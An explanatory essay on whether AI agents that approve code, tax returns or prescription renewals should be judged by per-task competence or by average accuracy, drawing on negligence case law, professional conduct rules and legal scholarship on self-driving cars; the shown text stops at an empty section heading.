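# Per-task competence standards for AI agents that sign off on consequential work

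## What it means for an AI agent to sign off on work

AI agents have begun to approve work that other people then rely on without checking. At some software companies, they approve code changes. In tax and medicine, they do most of the work before an approval, but a professional still gives it. The makers of these systems usually defend them by citing the average share of cases they got right. The law holds a professional who signs the same work to a standard of care, the level of skill and care it requires in a given case. An accountant with an excellent record must still be competent to prepare each new return, and must pass it on if it is too hard. Per-task competence means being competent at the particular task at hand, rather than scoring well across many tasks. Whether an AI agent can have this competence, and how anyone could tell, are questions for lawyers, statisticians and machine-learning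 researchers.

### Agents, averages and confidence

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening files, running other software and filling in forms, without a person prompting each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Engineers call such programs "autonomous". In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) distinguish the engineers' meaning, which is only functional independence, from the meaning philosophers take from Kant, which is the capacity of a rational being to give itself moral law. They argue that no current AI system has that capacity, and that people who explain a failure by the system's "autonomous nature" draw attention away from whoever trained it, set its permissions and put it to work. Likewise, if an agent can approve something,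 some organisation allowed it to. That organisation is the deployer. The organisation that built the agent is the developer, and one company can be both.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Average accuracy is the share of attempted tasks that the system got right. People rely heavily on such figures in practice. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that an AI from the health technology company Doctronic chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99% of cases, and that this result convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. A plan that matches the clinician's can still be wrong, and the figure doesn't show whether the disagreements in the other 1% were trivial or dangerous.

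An average also depends on what counts as one task. If an agent gets each entry on a tax return right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, only about 90% of its 100-entry returns will be free of error (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Magnetic, whose agent prepares tax returns, guarantees accuracy for the whole return for this sort of reason. Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* explains that a home office deduction entered in the wrong place makes the return incorrect.

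Escalation means handing a case to a human or a more capable system instead of signing it. Abstention is broader and covers any time the agent declines to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes the case. For example, a chatbot abstains when it says it does not know, while an agent escalates when it puts a tax return in a senior accountant's queue with a note on what is wrong.

To escalate the right cases, an agent needs a meaningful estimate of its own chance of being right. An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its results, so that cases given 90% turn out right 90% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that gives every case 98% and gets 98% of them right overall is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a hard case from an easy one.

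### Drafting, recommending and signing

An AI agent can draft, recommend or sign off. It drafts when it produces work that a person then reviews, corrects and adopts. It recommends when it also gives a verdict, such as "ready to approve", and a person decides what to do with it. It signs off when others act on its approval without redoing the work, even if the approval has no signature or legal status. The work is consequential if errors in it can cause someone serious physical, financial or legal harm.

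Changing one setting can turn an AI agent from a reviewer that only recommends into one that signs off. Programmers who want to change a shared body of code submit a "pull request", and many teams require someone else's approval before the change goes in. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes two settings for the company's AI reviewer. By default, the reviewer posts an assessment of whether the change is ready, which does not count toward the team's required approvals. If an administrator turns on the other setting, the reviewer's approval does count. The AI may review the code in exactly the same way under both settings. Administrators can also choose which files it may approve, and its approval lapses if a programmer adds new code afterward, as a human reviewer's would.

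United States tax law makes a comparable distinction between people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tax return preparer* (2011), the signing preparer is the individual with "primary responsibility for the overall substantive accuracy" of the return, and anyone else who prepares a substantial part of it for pay is a nonsigning preparer. A related rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other assessable penalties with respect to the preparation of tax returns* (2017), gives examples. In one, a lawyer must sign an estate tax return after gathering the facts, deciding how the law applies, and reviewing the form that a computer service calculated and printed. In another, a contractor collects a partnership's information and sorts it into categories on a worksheet. An employee at head office checks that the worksheet is properly completed, but not whether the information is accurate, and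 a computer fills in the return. The contractor must sign, even though the employee saw the work last. A colleague may sign for a preparer who is away, but only after reviewing both the client's information and the preparation of the return.

The signer is therefore whoever is responsible for the accuracy of the work as a whole, and checking it for completeness does not make someone else the signer. Because the rule refers to an individual, an AI agent is in the same position as the computer service, no matter how much of the lawyer's thinking it has taken over.

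Job titles don't always show who signs off on work. Before the web-hosting company Vercel let an agent approve code, it looked at how its engineers had been doing it. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, they had approved more than half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The fast approvals are stronger evidence of cursory review than the missing comments, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say. If a person approves an agent's recommendations that quickly, the agent is the one signing off.

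### Where agents sign, and where they stop short

Software has gone furthest in letting agents sign off on work. In the Vercel repository, which receives over 400 pull requests a week, an agent now reviews and merges 58% of them with no human reviewer. A language model first labels each change high-risk or low-risk, and changes to payments, security or login systems are supposed to go to a person. During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and engineers later reverted none of them. The true revert rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and it would not include faults that nobody noticed. Vercel also found that the model labeled 92% of security changes high-risk, so the other 8% could be caught only by the company's other rules, such as mandatory human review for protected files. The agent's sign-off is real, but most of the changes it approves are to styling, documentation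 and other things that are not very consequential.

Tax agents stop one step earlier, before sign-off. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes agents that only draft, giving accountants a starting point for their review. TaxGPT's agent comes closer to signing. According to Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, it enters the client's figures in the tax software, runs the diagnostics and flags whatever needs human judgment. A second agent then compares the return with the source documents and picks out sensitive items for an accountant, who signs off. The accountant's sign-off is needed because the US tax authority, the IRS, told practitioners in June 2026 that final decisions must rest with qualified professionals and that they remain fully responsible for work they produce with AI, according to WICPA's *IRS outlines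 AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026).

In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI recommends prescription renewals, but doctors were still reviewing its decisions seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Hospitals elsewhere are hesitant. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control the agents and answer for them. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him as saying that for now the health system is responsible.

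### A 98% average, taken apart

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether an agent is held to an average or a per-task standard. An accounting firm lets an agent prepare 5,000 tax returns and files them without redoing the work. A partner's name may be on the forms, but in practice the agent has signed them. An outside accountant later checks every return and finds that 100 are wrong. The agent's average accuracy is 98%, and the firm might well be pleased with that.

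Then the accountant sorts the results by type of return.

| Type of return | Returns | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 150 | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| All others | 4,850 | 4,840 | 10 | about 0.2% |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 2% |

Partnership returns are 3% of the work and contain 90% of the errors. The agent gets them right 40% of the time, so a partnership that relies on its 98% overall accuracy has a return that is more likely wrong than right. For other clients, the risk of an error is about 1 in 485, so neither group faces the 2% risk that the average implies. If the agent had got every partnership return wrong, its overall accuracy would have fallen only to 96.8%. One wrong partnership return can also make several other returns wrong, because it determines what each partner has to report.

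Once the table exists, the firm can fix the problem simply by telling the agent to escalate all partnership returns. The agent then signs 4,850 of the 5,000 returns, so its coverage, the share of cases it signs itself, is 97%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it signs, is 10 in 4,850, or about 0.2%. That is roughly a tenth of the old rate, although the agent is no better at tax.

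The returns that the agent passes on take human time, and some of that time is wasted. Of these 150 returns, 60 are needless escalations, which the agent would have got right. The 10 wrong returns among those it signs are missed escalations, which it should have passed on. The 0.2% error rate covers only the returns the agent signs. If the accountants who take over the partnership returns get one in ten of them wrong, they add 15 errors, and the firm's total is 25 in 5,000, or 0.5%.

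Now suppose a different agent is also 98% accurate, but its 100 errors fall evenly across all types of return. Any 150 returns the firm pulls out will contain about 3 errors. The other 97 remain among the 4,850 the agent signs, so the error rate stays at 2%. A rule about the type of return won't help this firm, which needs a better agent or one that can recognise its own doubtful cases. Both agents would get the same score on a benchmark with the same mix of returns. That score would not show the danger the first agent poses to partnership clients, or that one line of instructions would remove most of it.

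In this example, the firm can identify a partnership return before the work starts, so it can put the limit in a written scope, which lists in advance the kinds of case the agent may sign and the data it must have. Accounting Today reports that Magnetic sets a similar limit, with its agent handling individual returns but no business or entity returns. The firm can't identify the 10 errors among the other 4,850 returns in advance by type of return. To catch them, the agent would have to estimate its chance of being right on each return and escalate whenever the estimate fell below a set threshold.

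Before the firm lets the agent sign again, it therefore needs to decide what standard applies, and whether 98% accuracy overall excuses getting one partnership's return wrong. It needs to know how the agent can recognize a case beyond its competence when nothing on the form indicates this. It must also decide what the agent should do with such a case, who should receive it, and what should be passed along with it. The firm, its clients and its regulators also need a way to check all this, which is difficult because a sign-off is meant to spare others from redoing the work.

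## What professional law and ethics ask of each piece of work

Suppose a human accountant, rather than an AI agent, had prepared the 5,000 tax returns in the last example and got 4,900 of them right. If a client with one of the 100 wrong returns sues for negligence, the court ordinarily asks whether the accountant prepared that return with the skill and care of a competent practitioner. Neither the 4,900 correct returns nor the error itself is enough to decide the case. Under ethics rules, which apply before anything has gone wrong, professionals should turn down work that is beyond their competence or get help with it.

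### What the client has to prove

A negligence claim succeeds only if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and so caused the claimant a loss. In English law, the claimant must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

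Professionals owe a duty to their clients and patients, but not to everyone who relies on their work. In Caparo Industries v Dickman (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Someone can therefore act on a careless sign-off, lose money, and have no claim against the person who gave it.

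A negligence claim can fail even when the carelessness is obvious, if the claimant can't prove that it caused the harm. *English law for the surgeon II* describes Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority, in which hospital staff failed to diagnose the extent of a boy's hip injury. He was left with a permanent disability, but he would have had a 75% risk of it even with the right diagnosis. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages for losing the 25% chance of avoiding it. The House of Lords overturned the award because the disability would probably have developed anyway. Successful lawsuits are therefore a poor measure of how often professionals are careless, since much careless work does no provable harm.

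### The ordinarily competent practitioner

Courts compare a professional with an ordinarily competent member of the same profession, not with a layperson or the field's leading specialist. The English test comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, which causes convulsions. His doctor gave him no relaxant drugs and did not have him held down, and he suffered severe fractures. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, a psychiatrist called by Bolam described the lack of restraint as "foolhardy", while other experts thought the doctor had acted properly. Bolam lost after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* notes that the case is widely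 accepted as the test for negligence in every profession.

This test could let a profession excuse its own bad habits, a danger the House of Lords addressed in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. A nurse called for a senior doctor, who did not come. Patrick's breathing failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered brain damage. The hospital accepted that the doctor should have come or sent someone else. She said her absence had made no difference because she would not have put a breathing tube into him anyway. The hospital would still have been liable if no competent doctor could have left him without a tube, and the experts were divided on that.

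The Lords held that a judge may reject the opinion of even distinguished experts if it has no logical basis. The judge must be satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible", as quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defend. The Lords thought the hospital's experts had done so, since inserting a tube has its own risks, and Patrick's family lost.

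American courts have traditionally relied even more on what professionals customarily do. In most industries, custom is only evidence of reasonable care. For example, in The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although tugboats did not generally carry them. For doctors and lawyers, by contrast, customary practice has usually been the standard itself. The District of Columbia's conduct rule for lawyers requires them to be as skilful and careful as other lawyers generally are in similar matters.

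Courts sometimes look beyond professional custom. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for not testing a woman under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people her age. Some states judge doctors by what a reasonably competent doctor would do, which leaves more room to criticise the custom. A customary standard is easier to apply because experts can testify to what their colleagues do, but it offers little guidance on work so new that no custom exists.

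### Reasonable care is not a right result

A professional can get a case wrong without being liable. As Berz puts it, liability follows from failing to make a reasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can turn out to be wrong. American law is similar. In *Ragan v. Steen*, a claim over injuries from X-ray treatment, the court held that doctors do not guarantee good results. The patient has to show that the doctor lacked the necessary skill and knowledge, or failed to use proper care and judgment.

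Gregson's *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person* collects cases in which English courts excused professionals who were wrong. A valuer told the owner of two oil paintings that they were worth £30 to £50. They sold at auction for £840, and later for more than £88,000 after someone suggested that George Stubbs had painted them. The Court of Appeal held that the valuer had not been negligent, because competent valuers can disagree and even be wrong. For property valuations, courts generally allow a margin of 10% either side of the right figure. This margin allows for uncertainty about the right price in each valuation, and the valuer must still take care with every property.

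An error is excusable if a reasonably competent practitioner might have made it. In Whitehouse v Jordan (1981), a doctor pulled repeatedly on a baby's head with forceps, and the baby had brain damage. The House of Lords held that the doctor was not negligent, but that an "error of judgment" can be negligence. Gregson argues that courts make allowance for some errors because the reasonable person is only human. Most of the excused errors were made under time pressure, and others involved tiring, repetitive work or difficult predictions. Gregson also finds that courts rarely excuse medical errors on this ground, so the allowance may protect doctors less than the general principle suggests.

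A good record doesn't excuse carelessly leaving out a necessary step. The Court of Appeal's *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017) shows why. An ambulance brought a 13-month-old girl to hospital before five in the morning, after her parents had seen her eyes rolling. A junior doctor asked why they had come but never learned about the eyes. The doctor examined the girl, diagnosed a respiratory infection and sent her home. She had a bacterial infection that led to meningitis, which left her profoundly deaf and with learning difficulties. Both sides agreed that if the doctor had referred her to the children's specialists, antibiotics would have prevented the injury.

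The Court of Appeal held the junior doctor negligent. She had testified that in all her years of practice, parents had mentioned rolling eyes without being asked. The court pointed out that she couldn't know how often parents had failed to mention something, so her experience was weaker evidence than it seemed. The trial judge had also reasoned that parents often bring children to hospital at odd hours without a particular trigger. Lady Justice Thirlwall answered that most children who come to an emergency department are not seriously ill, but that this does not excuse failing to ask the question that identifies the one who is.

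The appeal court found the doctor negligent without finding that she was a bad doctor. Lord Justice Jackson wrote that even good and conscientious doctors sometimes fall short. The court also assessed tasks within a single 25-minute consultation separately. The trial judge had found that the doctor was not negligent in missing subtle physical signs, because spotting them took more experience. The appeal succeeded because of how she questioned the parents, which is a basic skill that every hospital doctor should have. A professional can therefore be competent at one part of a case and negligent in another.

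Past results do not lower the standard once the facts are clear, but they can matter to other questions. A hospital may rely on them when hiring, and they may help a court decide whether a disputed mistake happened.

### When someone promises a result

A professional can take on a stricter obligation by contract. In Hawkins v. McGee (1929), a New Hampshire surgeon promised to give a boy "a hundred per cent perfect hand" and left him with a worse one. The boy's negligence claim failed, but the court held that a jury could treat the surgeon's words as a warranty of that result, so the boy did not need to prove that the surgeon had operated carelessly.

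Commercial contracts can have the same effect. In MT Højgaard v E.ON (2017), a contractor designed the foundations of two offshore wind farms using an international engineering standard that contained an error, and the foundations began to fail. The trial judge found that the contractor had used reasonable care, but the UK Supreme Court still held it liable for repairs costing over €26 million, because the technical requirements included a promise that the design would last 20 years. Magnetic's accuracy guarantee for tax returns is also a promise about results, although what a client can recover depends on the guarantee's terms.

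A contract may also change the standard of care. In FB, Lord Justice Jackson left open whether a client who hires a professional for their exceptional experience can expect more than ordinary competence. A patient in an emergency department usually has no say in who treats them, so the ordinary standard applies whether the doctor is new to the job or unusually well trained.

### Wilsher and the duty to refer

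*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* is the leading English case on inexperience and one of the most useful on when to ask for help. According to the House of Lords' 1988 judgment, Martin Wilsher was born in December 1978, nearly three months early and weighing 1,200 grams. He needed extra oxygen to survive, but too much could damage his eyes. To measure the oxygen in his blood, doctors passed a catheter, a thin tube with a sensor at its tip, into his navel. It should have gone into an artery.

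A junior doctor put the catheter into a vein by mistake, so the sensor measured a mixture of blood from the arteries and veins, and its readings were too low. An X-ray showed where the catheter was, but he did not notice the error. According to PolyU's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*, he asked a senior registrar, a more experienced doctor, to check his work, but the registrar missed the error too. Some hours later, the registrar replaced the catheter and put the new one into the same vein. Staff gave Martin more oxygen because of the low readings, and nobody found the mistake until the next morning. Martin later went blind in one eye and lost most of the sight in the other. His family sued the health authority, which was answerable for its doctors' negligence.

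In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the health authority argued that the court should take the doctors' inexperience into account, but two of the three Court of Appeal judges refused. Lord Justice Mustill tied the standard of care to the doctor's post, so that a patient in a specialist unit can expect the skill that each post there requires. Lord Justice Glidewell held that a trainee must meet the same standard as more experienced colleagues. The third judge, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, thought this unfair to people who take a junior post to learn. He would have held them responsible only for mistakes that a careful doctor with the same qualifications and experience would have avoided.

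All three judges nevertheless cleared the junior doctor and held the registrar negligent. The junior doctor had made a mistake but met his duty by asking the registrar to check. *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions* summarises Glidewell's view that hospitals can expect inexperienced doctors to consult senior colleagues where necessary, and that those who do will very probably have met their duty of care.

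The trial judge had awarded Martin £116,199.14, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award by a majority, reasoning that the registrar's negligence had added to the risk of blindness. The House of Lords set the award aside because no court had properly decided whether excess oxygen caused Martin's eye disease, which premature babies can develop for several other reasons. The Lords ordered a new trial on that point but did not disturb the findings about the two doctors.

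Wilsher makes the strict standard more workable. A beginner can meet it without an expert's skill in everything by recognising when a task calls for that skill and asking for help in time. Legal responsibility for the check then passes to the person who makes it. But the patient may be no safer. Martin's junior doctor did what the law required, and the mistake remained because the registrar looked at the same X-ray and missed it too.

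Consulting a superior does not always discharge the duty either. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *George Andrews v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2019) describes a Scottish case in which a junior doctor telephoned a consultant before sending a patient, Jean Graham, home. The consultant agreed to the discharge, and Graham later died. The hospital argued that the consultant's approval cleared the junior doctor. The judge disagreed, because the junior doctor had given the consultant inaccurate information about Graham's condition and any reasonably competent hospital doctor would have advised her to stay. Rose's *Duty of care owed by junior clinicians clarified* reports that the judge held that the junior doctor owed the patient a "stand-alone duty of reasonable care".

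The two cases differ partly in the evidence the senior doctor had. Martin's registrar could see the X-ray, while Graham's consultant knew only what the junior doctor said on the telephone. Senior approval is worth little if the senior person hasn't received the facts that matter, and it doesn't excuse a decision that the junior should have known was wrong.

American courts disagree about what standard to apply to trainee doctors. According to The Hospitalist, an Ohio court held an intern to a lower standard in Rush v. Akron General Hospital. CRICO's *Standards for Residents Same as Senior Physicians* reports that Rhode Island's Supreme Court held residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to the same standard as senior physicians. The position is clearer for a qualified doctor who takes on a specialist's work. In MDedge's example, an internist (a general physician for adults) who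 reads X-rays that colleagues would normally send to a radiologist will be judged as a radiologist in court. Anyone who keeps a case instead of referring it is therefore held to the standard of the person they could have sent it to.

### Rules on working within one's competence

Negligence law usually applies after someone has suffered harm, but professional bodies can enforce their conduct rules even if the client was unharmed. The model for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2023), which requires "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". The association cannot bind lawyers itself, so each state adopts its own version.

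The official comments explain how to judge competence "in a particular matter". In the version adopted by the Supreme Court of Missouri, the relevant factors include how complex and specialised the matter is, the lawyer's training and experience in the field, and how much time they can give to preparation. Another factor is whether they could refer the matter to a lawyer of established competence, consult one, or associate with one, which means bringing them in to share the work. According to *The Duty of Competence in the New Normal*, a lawyer with no experience of a type of case can still take it on competently by studying the field or associating with a lawyer who knows it.

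Under the comments, a lawyer may accept a case if reasonable preparation will make them competent. In an emergency, a lawyer may also advise outside their field when referring the client is impractical, but should do no more than the situation requires. According to the comments, perhaps the most fundamental legal skill is determining what kinds of legal problem a situation involves. A lawyer who overlooks the tax problem in a divorce won't think to call a tax lawyer.

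Dentists in the United Kingdom have a more direct duty to refer. Under the General Dental Council's standards, a dentist who does not feel confident to provide a treatment must refer the patient to a suitably trained colleague. This rule works only if the dentist's confidence is a good guide to their ability. MDDUS's *Working within ability* warns about overconfident practitioners who don't know they are incompetent. A dentist like that could sincerely believe no referral was necessary. A court would still compare the treatment with what a competent dentist, or a specialist if the work was specialised, would have provided.

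The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) allows engineers to take on work only if education or experience has qualified them in the specific technical field. They must not sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that others prepared outside their "direction and control". One engineer may coordinate a whole project and seal its documents, but only if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have signed and sealed that part.

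### What a signature or seal certifies

A professional's signature identifies a person who takes responsibility for particular work, and often certifies that they took certain steps before signing. It doesn't usually guarantee that the work is free of error.

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion and pleading. A lawyer who presents one of these papers to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have evidentiary support or probably will after further investigation, and its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Losing the case does not by itself break the rule, but citing a precedent without checking that it exists may, even if all of the lawyer's earlier filings were impeccable.

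An engineer's seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, showing that a licensed engineer prepared the plans or directed their preparation, and accepts professional responsibility for them. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same rods. The design was changed during construction so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineer who had sealed the structural drawings argued that he had relied on a colleague. In 1988, the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the discipline against him because state law made him responsible for the project that bore his seal, and he could not transfer that responsibility to the colleague.

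An audit opinion states whether a company's financial statements are fair "in all material respects", meaning that they contain no error or omission large enough to matter to the people who use them. Auditors give reasonable assurance of this, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. For American public companies, the audit firm signs the report and separately discloses the name of the engagement partner, who leads the audit. In the United Kingdom, the lead partner signs in their own name on behalf of the firm.

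The engagement partner on an audit cannot personally redo all of the team's work, which may have taken thousands of hours. The standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, still hold the partner responsible for the whole engagement, including supervision of the team. A reviewer from outside the team must approve the report before the firm issues it, but the partner remains responsible.

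Auditors can also decline to give an opinion. If they cannot get enough evidence about one part of the accounts, they may give a qualified opinion that states the exception. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts much more widely, they issue a disclaimer, a report in which they tell everyone who relies on the accounts that they are abstaining from an opinion and why.

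## Judging an AI's work by the single case or by its overall record

Courts judge a human professional on the case in dispute, however good the rest of their record is. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI's work should face the same test. Some would ask whether a competent person in the same situation would have made the same decision, while others would ask whether the system causes less harm overall than the people it replaces. Most of the argument so far has been about self-driving cars, but it applies to any agent that signs off on consequential work.

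### The computer driver

If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver for negligence. If software was driving, there may be no careless human in the car, and nobody can sue the software. The pedestrian may instead have to prove that the car is a defective product, which tends to require expensive evidence about its design.

Widen and Koopman (2023), a law professor and an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If a computer driver did something that would be negligent in a human, anyone it injured could sue the manufacturer for negligence. A pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light would need to show that the car ran the light, but not why the software made it do so. The manufacturer could still argue that the pedestrian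 was partly to blame, as a human driver can now.

For an agent that renews prescriptions, the equivalent test would compare each renewal with what a competent doctor would have done with the same file. But the agent can read a 400-page file in seconds and doesn't get tired. English courts have excused some human errors because people were working under time pressure or doing repetitive work. If courts applied the human standard unchanged, they would make allowances that software doesn't need.

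### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a manufacturer should not be able to answer a negligence claim just by showing that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. They agree that computer drivers should do less harm overall than humans, but treat that as one condition among several.

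The comparison depends heavily on which human drivers the manufacturer chooses. A computer driving a new car on empty city streets in fair weather will look safe beside the average American driver, who has an older car and sometimes drives in snow, at dusk or drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A computer driver that kept to the safest roads could therefore look several times safer than the average human without driving any better.

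Other equipment can also make the software look better than it is. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one automated driving feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. The cars still had a better record than the national fleet because they had modern safety equipment that most cars lacked. Similarly, an AI tax agent could look better than an accountant simply because it runs inside software that catches arithmetic errors.

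Reliable averages can also take a long time to collect. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and in 2023 robotaxi companies each claimed to have driven one to three million miles. If deaths are independent, a fleet with no deaths must drive about 222 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human one. At the human rate, a fleet would average three deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none is e^−3, or about 5%. This objection is weakening for cars, since the robotaxi company Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. It still applies to new agents, and to existing ones after an update that changes how they behave.

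Even an accurate average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen imagine computer drivers that halve road deaths, but the only people they kill are children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives from which the pedestrians get no benefit. The partnerships in the accounting example are in a similar position if a human accountant would have got more of their returns right.

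In Goodall's example, a ban on every such transfer would result in 900 more deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that their rule may limit the technology's benefits. The choice is often less stark, though, because the manufacturer can use a pattern among the victims to find what to fix, as the accounting firm could with its pattern of errors.

Their last objection is that a good average can include acts that nobody would excuse in a person. Saving 1,000 lives, they write, does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". A driver's clean record may reduce the sentence for running a red light while drunk, but it does not affect guilt. American car safety regulators also tend to look at particular behaviours. Tesla had to recall nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through stop signs, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate.

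### The case for the overall record

Judging single cases can also hide problems. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet of robotaxis that brake without warning and so are hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars. In each crash, the driver behind is legally at fault. A court that looked at the crashes one at a time might never find the robotaxi at fault, and only the fleet's record would reveal the problem. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety statistics to include every crash, regardless of blame.

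Courts already look beyond the single case in product liability law. When someone claims a product's design is defective, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. The manufacturer chose the design once for all its customers, so the court has to consider the design's effects on all of them.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). The same operating system drives every car in a fleet, so the fleet in effect has one driver. If a car crashes while the system is working properly, the crash results from the same design that produced the fleet's safe journeys. Geistfeld would therefore have courts ask whether the fleet's overall performance is reasonably safe, which a manufacturer could show through extensive testing before sale. The manufacturer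 would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk of a crash, and would still be liable for malfunctions such as programming errors.

This approach accounts for a difference between software and people. A doctor's good record is weak evidence that she was careful on a particular day, but the record of one version of a program is better evidence of how it handled a particular case, because every copy works the same way. A jury that sees only the injured claimant may also overlook the people the system saved, and a change that would have prevented one crash might cause others.

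Geistfeld's argument is harder to apply to agents built on language models. The same model may handle the same case differently each time, and each deployer gives it different instructions, software and data, so there may be no single "driver" whose record a court could examine. Malfunctions are also hard to distinguish from ordinary performance. A car's brakes either work as designed or they don't, but if a language model overlooks a plain warning in a patient's file, a lawyer could call that either a malfunction or an expected error of an imperfect design.

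### The reasonable computer and AI malpractice

Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, combines the two tests in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He points out that a person who causes an accident is liable only for negligence, while the supplier of a machine that causes the same accident may face strict liability, which means paying for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. He argues that this difference discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

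Abbott would let a supplier escape strict liability by proving that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. Courts would then judge the machine's act as they would a person's, without examining its design. The machine's overall record thus determines which rule applies before the court uses the single case to decide whether the supplier pays. Once machines are generally safer than people, Abbott would hold people to the standard of a "reasonable computer". A driver could then be liable for an accident that a computer would have avoided, even if no human could have.

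In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, looks instead at the developer's conduct. He considers whether courts should judge people who build AI models by the customs of their profession, as they often judge doctors. He thinks this standard suits essential work on which experts legitimately disagree. AI development did not yet seem essential to him, so he favoured strict liability for now. He thought courts could later apply the professional standard where experts still disagreed and ordinary reasonable care where they agreed on good practice.

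A professional standard for developers would leave a gap if it were the only route to compensation. A developer can build and test an agent as well as any competent developer would, and the agent can still approve something absurd. The developer would have met the standard, so a client who relied on that approval would get no compensation.

### Half the errors, and one that no doctor would make

Suppose doctors renew 10,000 prescriptions and make 40 harmful errors. Ten are careless, and the other 30 are errors that a competent doctor might make, such as misjudging an ambiguous blood test. An agent handling the same renewals makes 20 harmful errors, 19 of which involve ambiguous evidence. The other is an error that no competent doctor who opened the patient's file would have made. The agent renews a woman's blood pressure drug even though her file begins with a warning that the drug made her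 throat swell shut last month.

If courts judged the agent as Widen and Koopman would judge a computer driver, the woman would win, and the 19 other patients probably would not. The result would be the same under Abbott's test, because the agent has proved safer than a doctor, so the court would compare this renewal with what a reasonable person would have done. Under Geistfeld's approach, she could lose if the agent's overall performance was reasonably safe, unless her lawyers showed that the error was a malfunction or that a better design would have prevented it. A simple check of each drug against the warnings in the file might be such a design, so even product liability would not necessarily let the company rely on the agent's average performance.

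Abbott's later standard could be worse for her. If every comparable agent ignored warnings of this kind, a court might conclude that a reasonable computer would have done the same. This could easily happen, because agents from different companies may run on the same language model and share its weaknesses.

The woman's claim does not make this agent too expensive to use, because the company pays for one error, while the doctors would have been liable for ten. The harder case is a second agent that also makes 20 errors, but every one is an error no competent doctor would make.

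| Who renews the prescriptions | Harmful errors | Errors no competent doctor would make |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 40 | 10 |
| First agent | 20 | 1 |
| Second agent | 20 | 20 |

The second agent harms half as many patients as the doctors do, yet under a single-case test its company pays twice as many claims. The best argument for judging AI by its overall record is that 20 more patients are harmed if the cost of those claims keeps the agent out of use.

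This argument is weaker if the errors are easy to prevent. A simple check could often catch errors that any competent doctor would notice, and the prospect of 20 claims gives the company a reason to add one. Even if no check would work, a system's good overall record does little to justify denying compensation to the people it injures. Lawmakers could compensate them without requiring proof of fault, as the United States does for certain vaccines, which prevent far more harm than they cause but injure a few people.

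### Who answers in England

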